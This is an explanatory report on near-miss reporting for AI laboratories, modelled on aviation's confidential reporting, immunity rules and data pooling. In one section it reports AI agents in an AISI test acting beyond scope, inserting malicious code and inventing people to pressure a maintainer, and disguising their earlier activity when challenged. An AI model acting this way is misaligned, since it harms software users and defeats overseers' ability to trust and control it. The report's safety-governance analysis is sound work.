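# Near-miss reporting across AI laboratories: non-punitive rules, anonymised sharing and legal protection

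## What a near miss is, and why companies keep it to themselves

Near-miss reporting is the practice of recording events that almost caused harm and passing the record to people who can act on it. Aviation, nuclear power, chemical production, construction and healthcare all have systems for it, because serious accidents are too rare for an industry to learn everything it needs from them. AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now have similar events to report. Their newest systems work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and some agents have done things that nobody asked for. Other laboratories could learn from these episodes, even those that caused no harm. Yet Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted near-miss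 surveillance for AI of the kind that mature high-risk industries run. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organisations that deploy AI to build such channels and to treat near misses as data about the health of the whole deployment, rather than as one user's anecdote.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident, but a safeguard, a person or luck stopped it. A hazard is an ongoing condition that makes either possible.

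Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, gives an everyday example in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He was flying over California when another radio call drowned out part of an instruction from air traffic control. He thought he could enter a controlled zone, but the controller had told him to stay out. He clipped a corner of the zone, and nothing happened. The hazard was the use of two similar phrases ("you are cleared" and "remain clear") on a channel where one voice can block another. The near miss was his flight through airspace where he might have met another aircraft.

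In an AI example from July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking challenge and deliberately left them connected to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so this was a near miss for the software's users. AISI still counted it as an incident because the agent had acted outside the scope of the test. Accascina's flight was also both a near miss and an incident, since he broke an airspace rule. Whether an event counts as a near miss therefore depends on which harm is being considered.

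The same distinction applies to trivial cases. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check the price. This was a small incident, but it would have been a near miss if a confirmation screen had appeared and the user had pressed "cancel".

Published definitions classify near misses differently. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events that led to harm, and puts near misses under "AI hazard", together with every other circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both harm events and near misses, and "hazard" for a condition of the system before anything has happened. The malicious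 code that the maintainer turned away is therefore a hazard in the first scheme and an incident in the second, and two databases built on these definitions would give different totals for the same month. An older healthcare definition, in the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004), counts as a near miss any act or omission that could have harmed a patient but did not, whether because of chance, prevention or mitigation. The US government's wording of October 2026, reproduced in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident.

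### Who reports, and under what promise

Debates about reporting tend to run together four choices that a designer can make separately.

One distinction is whether a report comes from an employee or a company. An engineer who tells her employer that an agent nearly wiped a customer's database makes an employee report, and an employer that passes the account to an outside body makes a company report. ABS, a ship classification society, says individuals are deterred by fear of blame, discipline, embarrassment and legal liability, and by having to write the report in their own time. Companies worry about lawsuits, regulators and rivals. Protecting the company does little for the engineer, because a resentful manager can still punish her even if the law keeps corporate records out of court. A manager's promise not to punish her also doesn't prevent anyone else from suing. But the two levels of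 reporting do affect each other. Wei and Heim note that fear of reprisal affects reporting within a company when the government requires the company to pass reports on without anonymity.

Reporting can also be either mandatory or voluntary. A duty to report works best for events that harm someone, because an inspector may hear of them even if the company doesn't report them. A near miss often leaves no evidence outside the company. In the nine US industries that Wei and Heim studied, mandates generally cover deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. A proposal that Bloomberg Government reported would divide AI reporting the same way, with mandatory reports of deaths and disrupted infrastructure and voluntary reports of near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) outlines a different mix, in which model developers must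 report and downstream users can do so voluntarily.

Confidential and anonymous reports are easy to confuse. The receiver, the body that takes in and analyses reports, knows who wrote a confidential report but tells nobody, while even the receiver doesn't know who wrote an anonymous one. This difference determines whether anyone can contact the reporter to ask, for example, which version of the model was running. Wei and Heim observe that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make follow-up difficult or impossible, and that people still fear being identified even when the system is anonymous. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes aviation's safety reports as anonymous, but the NASA-run system to which Accascina sent his report is confidential.

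Under a non-punitive policy, an organisation promises, within stated limits, not to punish people for making honest reports. Their conduct at work can still have consequences. To reconcile the two, an organisation can learn from honest errors and discipline people for recklessness, a practice safety specialists call "just culture".

Whether an act is an error, unnoticed risk-taking or recklessness depends on what the person knew and chose, whatever the outcome. An engineer who mistypes a firewall rule and so gives a test agent access to the internet has made an error. A competent colleague could have done the same, and punishing her will not prevent the next typo, whereas an automatic check might. A colleague who leaves the access open because his whole team does so to save time, and nobody has seen it go wrong, has taken a risk that he had stopped noticing. The usual response is to coach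 him and remove whatever made the short cut attractive. An engineer who sees an alarm, understands that the agent is contacting strangers, and mutes the alarm so that the run will finish before a deadline is reckless. He consciously disregarded a serious risk without a good reason, and filing a report afterwards does not excuse that. A common check is to ask whether a peer with the same training and information would plausibly have done the same.

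Real cases often fall in between. AISI wrote that open internet access had been common practice in evaluations of advanced models, and that it had not revisited the trade-off quickly enough as the models improved. When a practice is common across a profession, it is better evidence of how the system works than of how careful the person who configured the test was.

Just culture is harder to apply to companies. It developed around individual workers, and a company that skips a safeguard to keep a launch date has usually made a documented and budgeted decision. Wei and Heim report a consensus in the literature that self-reporting of near misses should be non-punitive because no harm occurred. That reason depends on the outcome, which people are supposed to ignore under just culture, and a reckless act is still reckless when luck makes it harmless. Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both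 learning and accountability, because the two goals require conflicting designs, and they suggest that separate systems may be needed to serve both.

### What near misses add to a clean record

Suppose an agent has completed N runs without an accident, meaning an incident that does harm. If the true chance of an accident per run is r, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − r)^N. The largest r that still leaves a clean record at least a 5% chance solves (1 − r)^N = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/N because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/N is the 95% upper bound on the accident rate. A thousand clean runs therefore support a claim no stronger than "below 0.3%", and a claim of "below one in a million" needs three million clean runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on drug side effects, adds that readers should check how thoroughly anyone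 looked before trusting a count of zero, which applies equally to software.

AISI ran its challenge 122 times and found no real-world harm. This offers little reassurance, because the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 2.5% per run (3/122, the approximate 95% upper bound).

Near misses allow a second calculation:

accident rate ≈ (rate of near misses) × (chance that the last safeguard fails)

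In 10 of the 122 runs an agent took action on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned. Counting each of those runs as a near miss gives a rate of 8.2%. Now suppose, and this figure is invented, that someone had tested the last safeguard separately by sending 500 disguised malicious contributions to volunteer maintainers, of whom 10 approved one. The safeguard then fails 2% of the time, and the estimated accident rate is 0.082 × 0.02, about 0.16%, or one run in 600. Clean runs alone would need to number about 1,800 before their upper bound came down that far. (The 0.16% is a best estimate, with an uncertainty of its own, and not a bound.)

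The improvement comes almost entirely from the separate test of the safeguard. Without that test, the record shows only that the safeguards held ten times out of ten, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Multiplying that by 8.2% gives 2.1%, hardly better than the 2.5% from the clean record alone. A laboratory that reports a near miss without saying what stopped it, and how dependable that barrier is, leaves out the more useful half of the information.

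The estimate also assumes that the runs were alike and independent, and AISI's were neither. Nine of the ten runs were among 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left accounts and instructions on the public site GitHub that later agents found and used. The formula also assumes that someone noticed every near miss, that accidents happen in the same way as near misses, and that the safeguard's failure rate stays constant. The last assumption is the weakest for AI because, unlike the hazards a cockpit warning detects, an agent can try to get around a safeguard. AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. AISI warned that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, which might not hold against a more capable agent. It also cautioned that a small number of events under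 very specific conditions cannot show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety departments use a ready-made ratio instead of such estimates. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich studied insurance data on industrial accidents and proposed that, of every 330 events, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. People draw this 300:29:1 ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the tip.

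The evidence for the numbers is thin. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive care units, notes that people call the ratio a law although it was only an estimate, and that more than thirty years passed before Frank Bird tested it on some 1.75 million accidents. The proportions also depend on the definitions. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes a later version of the triangle with 600 unsafe acts at the base, then 30 near misses, 10 minor injuries and one major injury, which reduces the near misses per major injury from 300 to 30. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. These figures give no reason to expect any particular ratio for AI agents.

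The more consequential claim behind the numbers is that minor and major events have the same causes, so reducing minor events will also reduce major ones. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* summarises the dispute over this claim. Critics argue that accidents come mainly from poor management systems and not, as Heinrich thought, from what individual workers do. Defenders point to statistical work that supports the theory for occupational accidents. In practice, industries have mostly acted on the defenders' view. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* lists British railways, German industry and Australian mining among the sectors that analyse near misses for operator errors and system deficiencies.

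One can test the claim in any field by assigning causes from a single list to a set of accidents and a set of near misses, then comparing the two. If faulty permissions turn up in a third of the near misses and a third of the accidents, then fixing permissions should reduce both. If the accidents come mostly from a cause that hardly appears among the near misses, then fixing the causes of near misses will prevent few accidents. Studying a hundred unwanted egg purchases, for example, may not help anyone learn how a model could copy itself to an outside server. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), who studied near-miss reporting for the US Department of Defense, say only that analysing near misses may help to find precursors they share with mishaps. ABS notes that the comparison works only if people name the root causes of near misses and accidents consistently. Sidhu and colleagues found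 no standard classification of AI incidents, so AI does not yet meet this condition.

### A count of reports is not a rate of events

The number of reports equals the number of near misses times the share that somebody notices and reports. Suppose a laboratory has 100 near misses in one year and its staff report 10% of them. The next year it has 60, and after a campaign to encourage reporting, staff report 40%. Reports rise from 10 to 24 even though the laboratory has become safer.

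Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a change in the number of reports reflects a change in incidents or in reporting. Near misses in NASA's aviation database more than doubled in a decade, and *Airline Close Calls*, a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes the New York Times as finding it unclear whether safety had worsened or reporting had increased. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises against using reporting rates from a spontaneous reporting system to say how frequent a side effect is. A lack of reports is just as ambiguous. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents respond that they have had no burglary with one where only 10% give that response, and only the first result shows that burglary is rare.

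Estimates of how many incidents go unreported are rare. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US were reported. AI has nothing comparable. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026, and put the likely number at over 80. He sells protection against such events and did the count himself, but nobody has a better estimate of the total. Ranking laboratories by these counts would penalise the ones that looked hardest for incidents.

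### The decision to report

A company that has just had a near miss can fix its own system without telling anyone. Whether it also tells others depends on a comparison that can be written in one line. It reports if

b > c + p × L

where b is its own benefit from reporting, c the cost of preparing and handling the report, p the chance that someone uses the report against it, and L the loss if they do. One quantity is absent: G, the gain to all the other companies that read the report and avoid the same failure. The industry as a whole is better off when b + G > c + p × L. Economists call G an externality, a benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

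The numbers in this example are invented. An agent at one of ten laboratories almost publishes customer data because of a flaw in a widely used software tool. Reporting the near miss would bring the laboratory advice and goodwill worth 20,000 dollars (b), but would take 30,000 dollars' worth of engineers' and lawyers' time (c). There is also a 2% chance (p) that the report surfaces in a lawsuit or an enforcement case and leads to a loss of 5 million dollars (L), which makes the expected loss (p × L) 100,000 dollars. The laboratory would lose 110,000 dollars overall by reporting, so it reasonably stays quiet. A report would have saved each of the other nine laboratories 40,000 dollars, or 360,000 in all, so the industry forgoes a net gain of 250,000 dollars.

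Each remedy acts on a particular term. The table gives the laboratory's own net result in thousands of dollars.

| Remedy | Term | Net result for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 − 30 − 100 = −110 |
| A legal shield or removal of identities cuts the chance of hostile use to 0.2% | p | 20 − 30 − 10 = −20 |
| A cap on liability cuts the loss to 1 million | L | 20 − 30 − 20 = −30 |
| A short standard form cuts handling to 10 | c | 20 − 10 − 100 = −90 |
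| Only contributors may read the pooled reports, which raises the benefit to 60 | b | 60 − 30 − 100 = −70 |
| A duty to report, with a fine of 1 million and a 5% chance of discovery | adds an avoided fine of 50 | 20 + 50 − 30 − 100 = −60 |
| Legal shield and contributors-only access together | p and b | 60 − 30 − 10 = +20 |

No single remedy is enough here, but that result depends on the chosen numbers. Whatever the numbers, a company with a perfect legal shield, with p at zero, will still stay silent if the paperwork costs more than the company gets back. Better circulation of lessons has a similar limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that agencies might share anonymised findings with other developers, which would raise G, but the company leaves G out of its calculation. The same document says that reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters have a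 common interest in tracking, or when combined with safe harbours, which are rules that limit how a report can be used against its author. In the model, a common interest raises b and safe harbours lower p.

The calculation makes real decisions look more precise than they are, because no company knows p or L. A legal department that can picture one ruinous lawsuit will give it more weight than its expected value. The company also can't decide whether to share a near miss unless an employee first reports it, and she has her own risks and benefits to weigh. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the human-factors specialist Antonio Cortés, who says that even in organisations with mature safety systems, a voluntary report is ultimately an individual decision. The Foundation lists confidence in confidentiality and the belief that reporting will change something among the factors that matter.

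### The proposal to copy aviation

In *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023), Kris Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued that existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, so they record harm after the fact and do not prevent it. A near miss can show how somebody averted a serious incident. Shrishak wanted developers, designers and deployers to have incentives to share such cases, and argued that aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting could serve as a guide. The Federation of American Scientists later published a plan for a voluntary AI incident hub that draws partly on the same model.

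In the decision described above, confidentiality and the absence of punishment reduce p and L. Because the scheme is voluntary, b has to come from somewhere else, and Wei and Heim doubt that it will. US railways copied the aviation system, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers compete in ways that discourage disclosure, and they have been reluctant to share data about their models and training. Aviation runs some of its programmes in partnership with labour unions, but AI companies have almost no unions. Harm from a general-purpose model can also occur in almost any industry, far from the people who built the model.

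Pilots file reports because doing so gives them limited immunity, but Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented under Accascina's article, expected lawmakers to balk at offering AI companies the same. He added that controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft stray even if nobody reports it, while a body that oversees AI through volunteered evidence has no comparable way to detect a problem. Immunity is most valuable to someone who may be caught anyway, so a laboratory whose near miss never left its own servers has much less reason to want it.

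## How US aviation protects the person who reports

The limited immunity that pilots receive for reporting goes back to the crash of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The plane was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a Virginia mountainside about 25 nautical miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and survived. They reported it, but only to their own company.

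### A warning that stayed inside one airline

The mistake concerned the phrase "cleared for the approach". According to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, a controller gave Flight 514 this clearance 44 nautical miles from the airport without an altitude limit. The captain had read 1,800 feet off the side view of his chart, and he took the clearance as permission to descend to that height at once. The chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch before a point called Round Hill. He noticed the higher figure on the way down, discussed it with his crew and decided that it did not apply. Pilots assumed that a controller who could see them on radar would not clear them to descend into a hill, while controllers assumed that pilots given this clearance would still follow the chart.

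The NASA paper *ASRS*, written in about 2002 and named after the reporting system that followed the crash, identifies the earlier crew's airline as United. In January 1974 United had started a programme that let pilots report anonymously, and it promised not to punish anyone over what they reported. When the October report came in, a company representative contacted the control tower at Dulles. He understood that controllers would in future give the clearance at about 30 miles and would normally watch the flight on radar. Several United pilots then reviewed the chart, and all of them read it correctly. United saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and sent a notice to its own crews. NASA later pointed out in its safety newsletter that the company had no established way to tell other airlines.

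The NTSB regretted that nobody had reported and investigated the October event more openly, because the warning might then have spread in time. But better reporting might not have been enough. The NTSB found that the US Air Force and TWA itself had told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. It said the FAA had known about the problem for several years, and it listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing factor in the crash. United's programme had worked as intended up to a point. A crew reported the event, the company investigated, and somebody spoke to FAA staff. After that, no one was responsible for warning the rest of the industry, and the people who could have changed the wording didn't.

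### Why the regulator could not be the receiver

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that fear of punishment kept pilots and controllers from reporting unsafe conditions, and asked the FAA for a reporting system with immunity. The FAA set one up within months. Under its advisory circular (a document explaining agency policy), *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

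The reports went to FAA headquarters. The form asked for a name and a signature, and had a box for requesting anonymity "to the extent permitted by law". A pilot who posted it had to trust that one FAA office would not give another information that could lead to the loss of his licence.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, did not trust the arrangement and wanted a third party to process the reports and protect their confidentiality, according to *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a blog post that quotes an FAA history. William Reynard, a director of the later Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that misgivings about the regulator's role soon became obvious, even though the FAA had promised not to use the information against the people who provided it. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, a research agency that cannot fine a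 pilot or suspend a licence. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 August 1975, less than four months after the first scheme began, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

The early waiver under NASA still covered everyone involved in an event, so the main change was in who received the reports. This is decent evidence that a promise of immunity is worth little if the agency that can penalise people also receives their reports. It isn't conclusive, because the FAA's scheme was short-lived and the best account of its failure comes from people who ran its replacement. Linda Connell, another director of the system, told the magazine of AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that it also helped to name NASA in the rules instead of promising an unspecified third party. An advisory committee drawn from across aviation helped to develop the system, and *ASRS* gives the committee's members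 much of the credit for persuading their unions and associations to use it. The FAA still provides most of the funding, so NASA's independence lies in its ability to withhold information from the FAA.

### What happens to one report

Suppose a first officer mishears an altitude and climbs 700 feet too high before the controller corrects her. That evening she fills in NASA's form online. The identity strip at the top has her name, address, phone numbers, and the type and date of the event. Below it, she enters details of the aircraft, weather and airspace, and describes in her own words what happened and why.

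NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. In Reynard's time, a lawyer with a background in aviation read each report to check this. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, in both cases with the reporter's name attached. Her report describes neither, so it goes to the analysts. Becky Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, says two analysts screen every report within three days. The analysts are pilots, controllers, dispatchers and mechanics, and the senior ones each have more than 30 years' experience.

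The analysts first look for anything urgent. If the first officer misheard because two nearby flights had almost identical call signs, the analysts can remove her identity and send an alert to the FAA or whoever else can change the call signs. They also look for other reports of the same event. The controller may have filed one too, and the analysts may learn more from the two accounts together than from either alone.

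An analyst may telephone the person who filed the report to ask what they expected to hear, or how long they had been on duty. This is possible only while the strip that identifies them is still attached to the report. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to them without keeping a copy. The report, which was confidential until then, is now anonymous, so NASA can no longer ask the person questions or reveal their name.

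The returned strip is the reporter's proof that she filed a report, and she produces it herself if she ever needs it. An early FAA circular instead gave the agency 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had filed a timely report on an incident, so NASA had to be able to connect an incident with a report.

Analysts then remove the remaining clues by hand, because the details that could identify a person vary from report to report. They delete the names of people and companies and make the date and time less exact. Some of these deletions remove useful information. Until 1995, according to the FAA, analysts also deleted the make and model of the aircraft, which would be very useful to a safety researcher. Aviation reports can now include such details because many crews fly the same type of aircraft. There are only a few leading AI laboratories, so comparable details could more easily identify the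 source of a report.

Finally, the analysts code the report using standard categories, and it may enter a database that anyone can search. Less than 20% of reports do, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data. Hooey counted more than 21,000 searches of the database a year. NASA also publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, and in Reynard's time each reporter received a copy along with the strip and a letter of thanks. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

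### What the immunity covers

The first officer now has two protections. Use immunity limits how the FAA may use her report, and transactional immunity limits the action it may take against her over the event. Reynard called use immunity essential but thought a reporting system might conceivably start without transactional immunity.

Federal regulation has provided use immunity since 1979. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, 14 CFR 91.25, the agency may not use a report to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA has also agreed not to ask NASA for anything that might reveal who was involved. According to the FAA's current circular, the system has had no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

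That circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also sets out the transactional immunity. The FAA may still find that the person committed a violation, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the person's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that discloses a lack of qualification or competency.
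3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event.
4. The person proves that he or she sent a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The FAA therefore waives the penalty but not the finding. A pilot may send NASA as many reports as she likes, but if the FAA finds that she committed a violation and waives the penalty, she cannot count on another waiver for a violation within the next five years.

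Each person must also file their own report, so a captain's report doesn't protect the first officer. The original waiver covered both, but the FAA narrowed it on 1 July 1979 after a dispute about whether reporters needed transactional immunity. Reynard believed that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. The waiver also has a weaker legal basis than use immunity, because it appears in a circular that, by its own terms, lacks the force of law.

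An invented case shows how the rules apply. On 3 March, a private pilot misjudges her position and strays into restricted airspace without noticing. On 24 March, an FAA inspector with the radar data phones her about it. She sends her report to NASA on 30 March, 27 days after the flight but only six days after she learned of the problem. She has no earlier violations, the mistake was inadvertent, and there was no accident or crime. The FAA can use its radar data to find that she broke the rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate.

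She would lose this protection if a controller had told her on 3 March that she was in the wrong place, because the ten days would then have ended on 13 March. Before the 2011 circular, the period ran from the event itself, so a pilot who first heard of a problem weeks later was too late. According to AOPA, many officials granted such pilots the waiver anyway.

In the second case, a pilot reaches the minimum altitude for his approach, still cannot see the runway, and descends further because his passengers are late for a meeting. He lands safely and reports to NASA the next morning. He doesn't qualify for the waiver, because he broke the rule on purpose. The FAA still cannot use his report, so if nobody else noticed, nothing will happen to him. If a controller saw the descent and told the FAA, the agency can suspend him on that evidence. If he had hit a fence and damaged the aircraft badly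 enough for the event to count as an accident, NASA would have forwarded his report with his name on it. NASA warns people on the form not to use it for accidents or crimes.

The waiver matters because, as Air Facts Journal explains, the FAA doesn't receive the NASA report that might prompt an investigation but usually has other information about the incident. Both immunities restrain only the FAA. They don't stop a passenger from suing or an employer from dismissing the pilot, although de-identification makes the report harder for either to use. An engineer at an AI laboratory has no equivalent of a pilot's certificate for a regulator to suspend. Her risks come mainly from her employer and the courts, so a copy of the FAA's waiver would do little to protect her.

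### When the airline, the union and the regulator read the report together

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an airline, its employees' union and the FAA sign an agreement that sets up a reporting programme for employees inside the company. A committee with representatives of all three reviews each report. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the committee votes on whether to accept the report. If it accepts by consensus, the FAA will generally take no action over an apparent violation, and the committee usually works out how to correct the problem. If it rejects the report, the employee could face FAA enforcement action.

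The company programme differs most clearly from the NASA system when a report is the only evidence of a violation. Suppose a mechanic reports that he forgot a required inspection, and nobody else knows. If he tells only NASA, the FAA does not find out who he is. If he tells the company programme, an FAA representative reads his account. The FAA will generally take no action if the report is accepted, but a rejection leaves him open to action over a violation the agency might never have discovered. Acceptance requires consensus among the three parties, so it matters that one of them represents employees. AI companies have almost no unions, so they would have to find someone else to fill that role.

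He can reduce the risk by also reporting to NASA within the ten days. If the committee then rejects his report, he can still claim the waiver, provided he meets the other conditions.

In return for this exposure, the airline gets a report it can act on directly, because the committee can look at the particular aircraft, route or training course. The company doesn't have to publish what it learns, and an order reproduced in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) protects information the agency receives through the programme from public disclosure. According to Air Facts Journal, more than 500 organisations have signed agreements. In January 2026, the FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2026) opened the programme to corporate groups that run a single safety system across several companies, and such a programme now satisfies the FAA's requirement for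 a confidential reporting system.

*ASRS* criticises programmes that are closed to outsiders. Fear of liability can distort an internal investigation even when reporters have limited immunity, and a company may be tempted to suppress a finding that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. If it doesn't share its reports, the rest of the industry learns nothing from them, as happened with United's report in 1974. NASA was defending its own model, but the paper also says that most airline programmes support sharing their data with NASA. Airlines also pool data among themselves under separate arrangements.

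### Two million reports and the accident rate

People have used the NASA system heavily from the start. Charles Billings, one of its founders, recorded 1,464 reports in its first quarter, in 1976. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) reported 32,000 a year, most of them from pilots. Linda Connell, in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, later gave a figure of about 38,000 a year. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* page now lists more than 2 million reports since 1976. The total was about 558,000 in 2002, so the average since then has been roughly 60,000 a year. Part of the growth comes from new channels, as some of these reports reach NASA through the airline programmes.

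It is harder to establish whether the system prevents accidents. The most direct evidence is how people responded to its warnings. In the first quarter, NASA sent out 130 alert bulletins and received replies about 108 of them. Recipients were taking action on 70, a little over half of those sent, although some of those hazards might have come to light anyway. By 2021 NASA had issued more than 6,800 alerts and similar notices, and 12 other countries had built systems of the same type. This shows that aviation authorities find the reports useful, but not how many accidents the system has prevented.

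Comparing accident rates before and after 1976 would not show whether reporting reduced accidents, because too much else changed at the same time. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* page, about the crash of TWA Flight 514, lists several other measures. The FAA required airlines to fit an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, with a deadline of December 1975, four months before the NASA system opened. It changed its procedures so that controllers gave altitude limits with clearances such as Flight 514's, and it modified their radar system to warn them when an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. Chart formats also became clearer. According to the FAA, the ground alarm and its successor helped to reduce crashes of this kind from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million.

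It is also hard to tell which reports led to fixes. Connell explains that NASA neither monitors nor demands corrective action, because people might report less if they thought it was taking sides. NASA can spread a warning that would once have stayed inside United, but it can't make the FAA rewrite an ambiguous phrase. An alert in October 1974 could have reached TWA's pilots before the crash, but it would also have gone to the FAA, which had already received similar warnings.

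The FAA advises against using the reports to determine trends or how common different problems are, because most reports are never verified, many events go unreported, and memory is unreliable even among experts. Senior pilots' estimates of how far they dropped in turbulence, for example, often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Researchers who search the database see an even narrower selection, because most submitted reports never enter it.

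Immunity can skew which incidents get reported. Reynard found human error in more than 70% of the reports, but that doesn't mean human error causes 70% of incidents. A pilot who has broken a rule by mistake gains protection by reporting it to NASA, while a passer-by who notices a badly placed sign has no penalty to avoid. A system that offered immunity for software mistakes would probably receive many reports of them too. The reports are therefore better for finding hazards than for measuring how common they are. If several crews report misreading the same chart in the same way, that is reason enough to check the chart, whatever share of crews they represent.

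## How competing airlines and nuclear operators pool their failures

NASA's system and the company programmes protect the person who reports, but neither gives an airline a reason to show its own records to a competitor. United's warning stayed inside United in 1974 because airlines had no arrangement for sharing safety information with each other. In October 2007, US airlines and the FAA launched a permanent one, called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It is a closer precedent for AI laboratories than either because its contributors are rival companies.

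Sources differ on whether there were four, seven or 11 founding airlines. Fifteen years later, 46 airlines were taking part, covering more than 99% of US airline operations, according to McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

### What an airline hands over

Airlines contribute the reports their staff file in company programmes, along with flight data. A recorder on each aircraft logs its speed, height, engine settings and much else. Software then checks the data from every flight and flags moments outside set limits, such as an approach flown too fast. This is flight-data monitoring, which US airlines call flight operational quality assurance.

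Crews can explain in a written report what they believed was happening. A flight data recorder can't capture that, but it does record events that nobody noticed or chose to report, along with the thousands of flights on which nothing went wrong. Analysts can therefore calculate the true rate of an event, which they can't do from voluntary reports alone. AI laboratories could do something similar with the logs of their agents' runs.

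Monitoring can also pay for itself before an airline shares anything. An early FAA estimate for a fleet of 50 aircraft put the cost at about 760,000 dollars a year and the savings on fuel, engine maintenance and accidents at 1.65 million.

*FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, is the best outside account of the pool. By January 2013 analysts had access to more than 136,000 staff reports and data from over 9 million flights, but coverage was patchy. Of the 44 member airlines, 39 sent pilots' reports, 24 sent flight data and only four sent cabin crew reports. One airline captured just 60 to 75% of its flight data each month because it lacked the maintenance staff to download the rest.

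### Who holds the data, and what a member sees

The data goes to MITRE, a non-profit company that runs a research centre for the FAA. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE and removes its own name and those of its crew before sending anything. ASIAS promises that contributors still own what they submit and that no other contributor can open it. MITRE has no commercial interest in the data.

In return, a member can compare its own results with a pooled figure for similar airlines. Suppose an airline flies 12 of every 1,000 approaches to a certain runway too fast (these numbers are invented). If the pooled figure is 4, the airline should look at its own training. If the pooled figure is also 12, the published approach is probably at fault, and retraining one airline's pilots won't fix it. An airline with only its own data can't tell which of these is the cause.

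At the time of the audit, an executive board oversaw every use of the data and approved every analysis. Its members included airlines, manufacturers, labour organisations, NASA and the regulator, the FAA, which therefore could not search the pooled data on its own initiative. A broader body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, has since taken over the board's role.

One early study concerned alarms that warn pilots of high ground. Crews over Northern California were getting alerts when they were in no danger, which could lead them to ignore a real one. MITRE's analysts combined data from several sources to find out what set the alarms off, then used the results to identify other places in the country with frequent alerts.

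More than 500 airline safety specialists also meet in person twice a year to share failures at a closed meeting called InfoShare. MITRE uses what it learns there to search the pooled data for the same problems at other airlines, which can show how often they occur across the industry.

### What the regulator gives up

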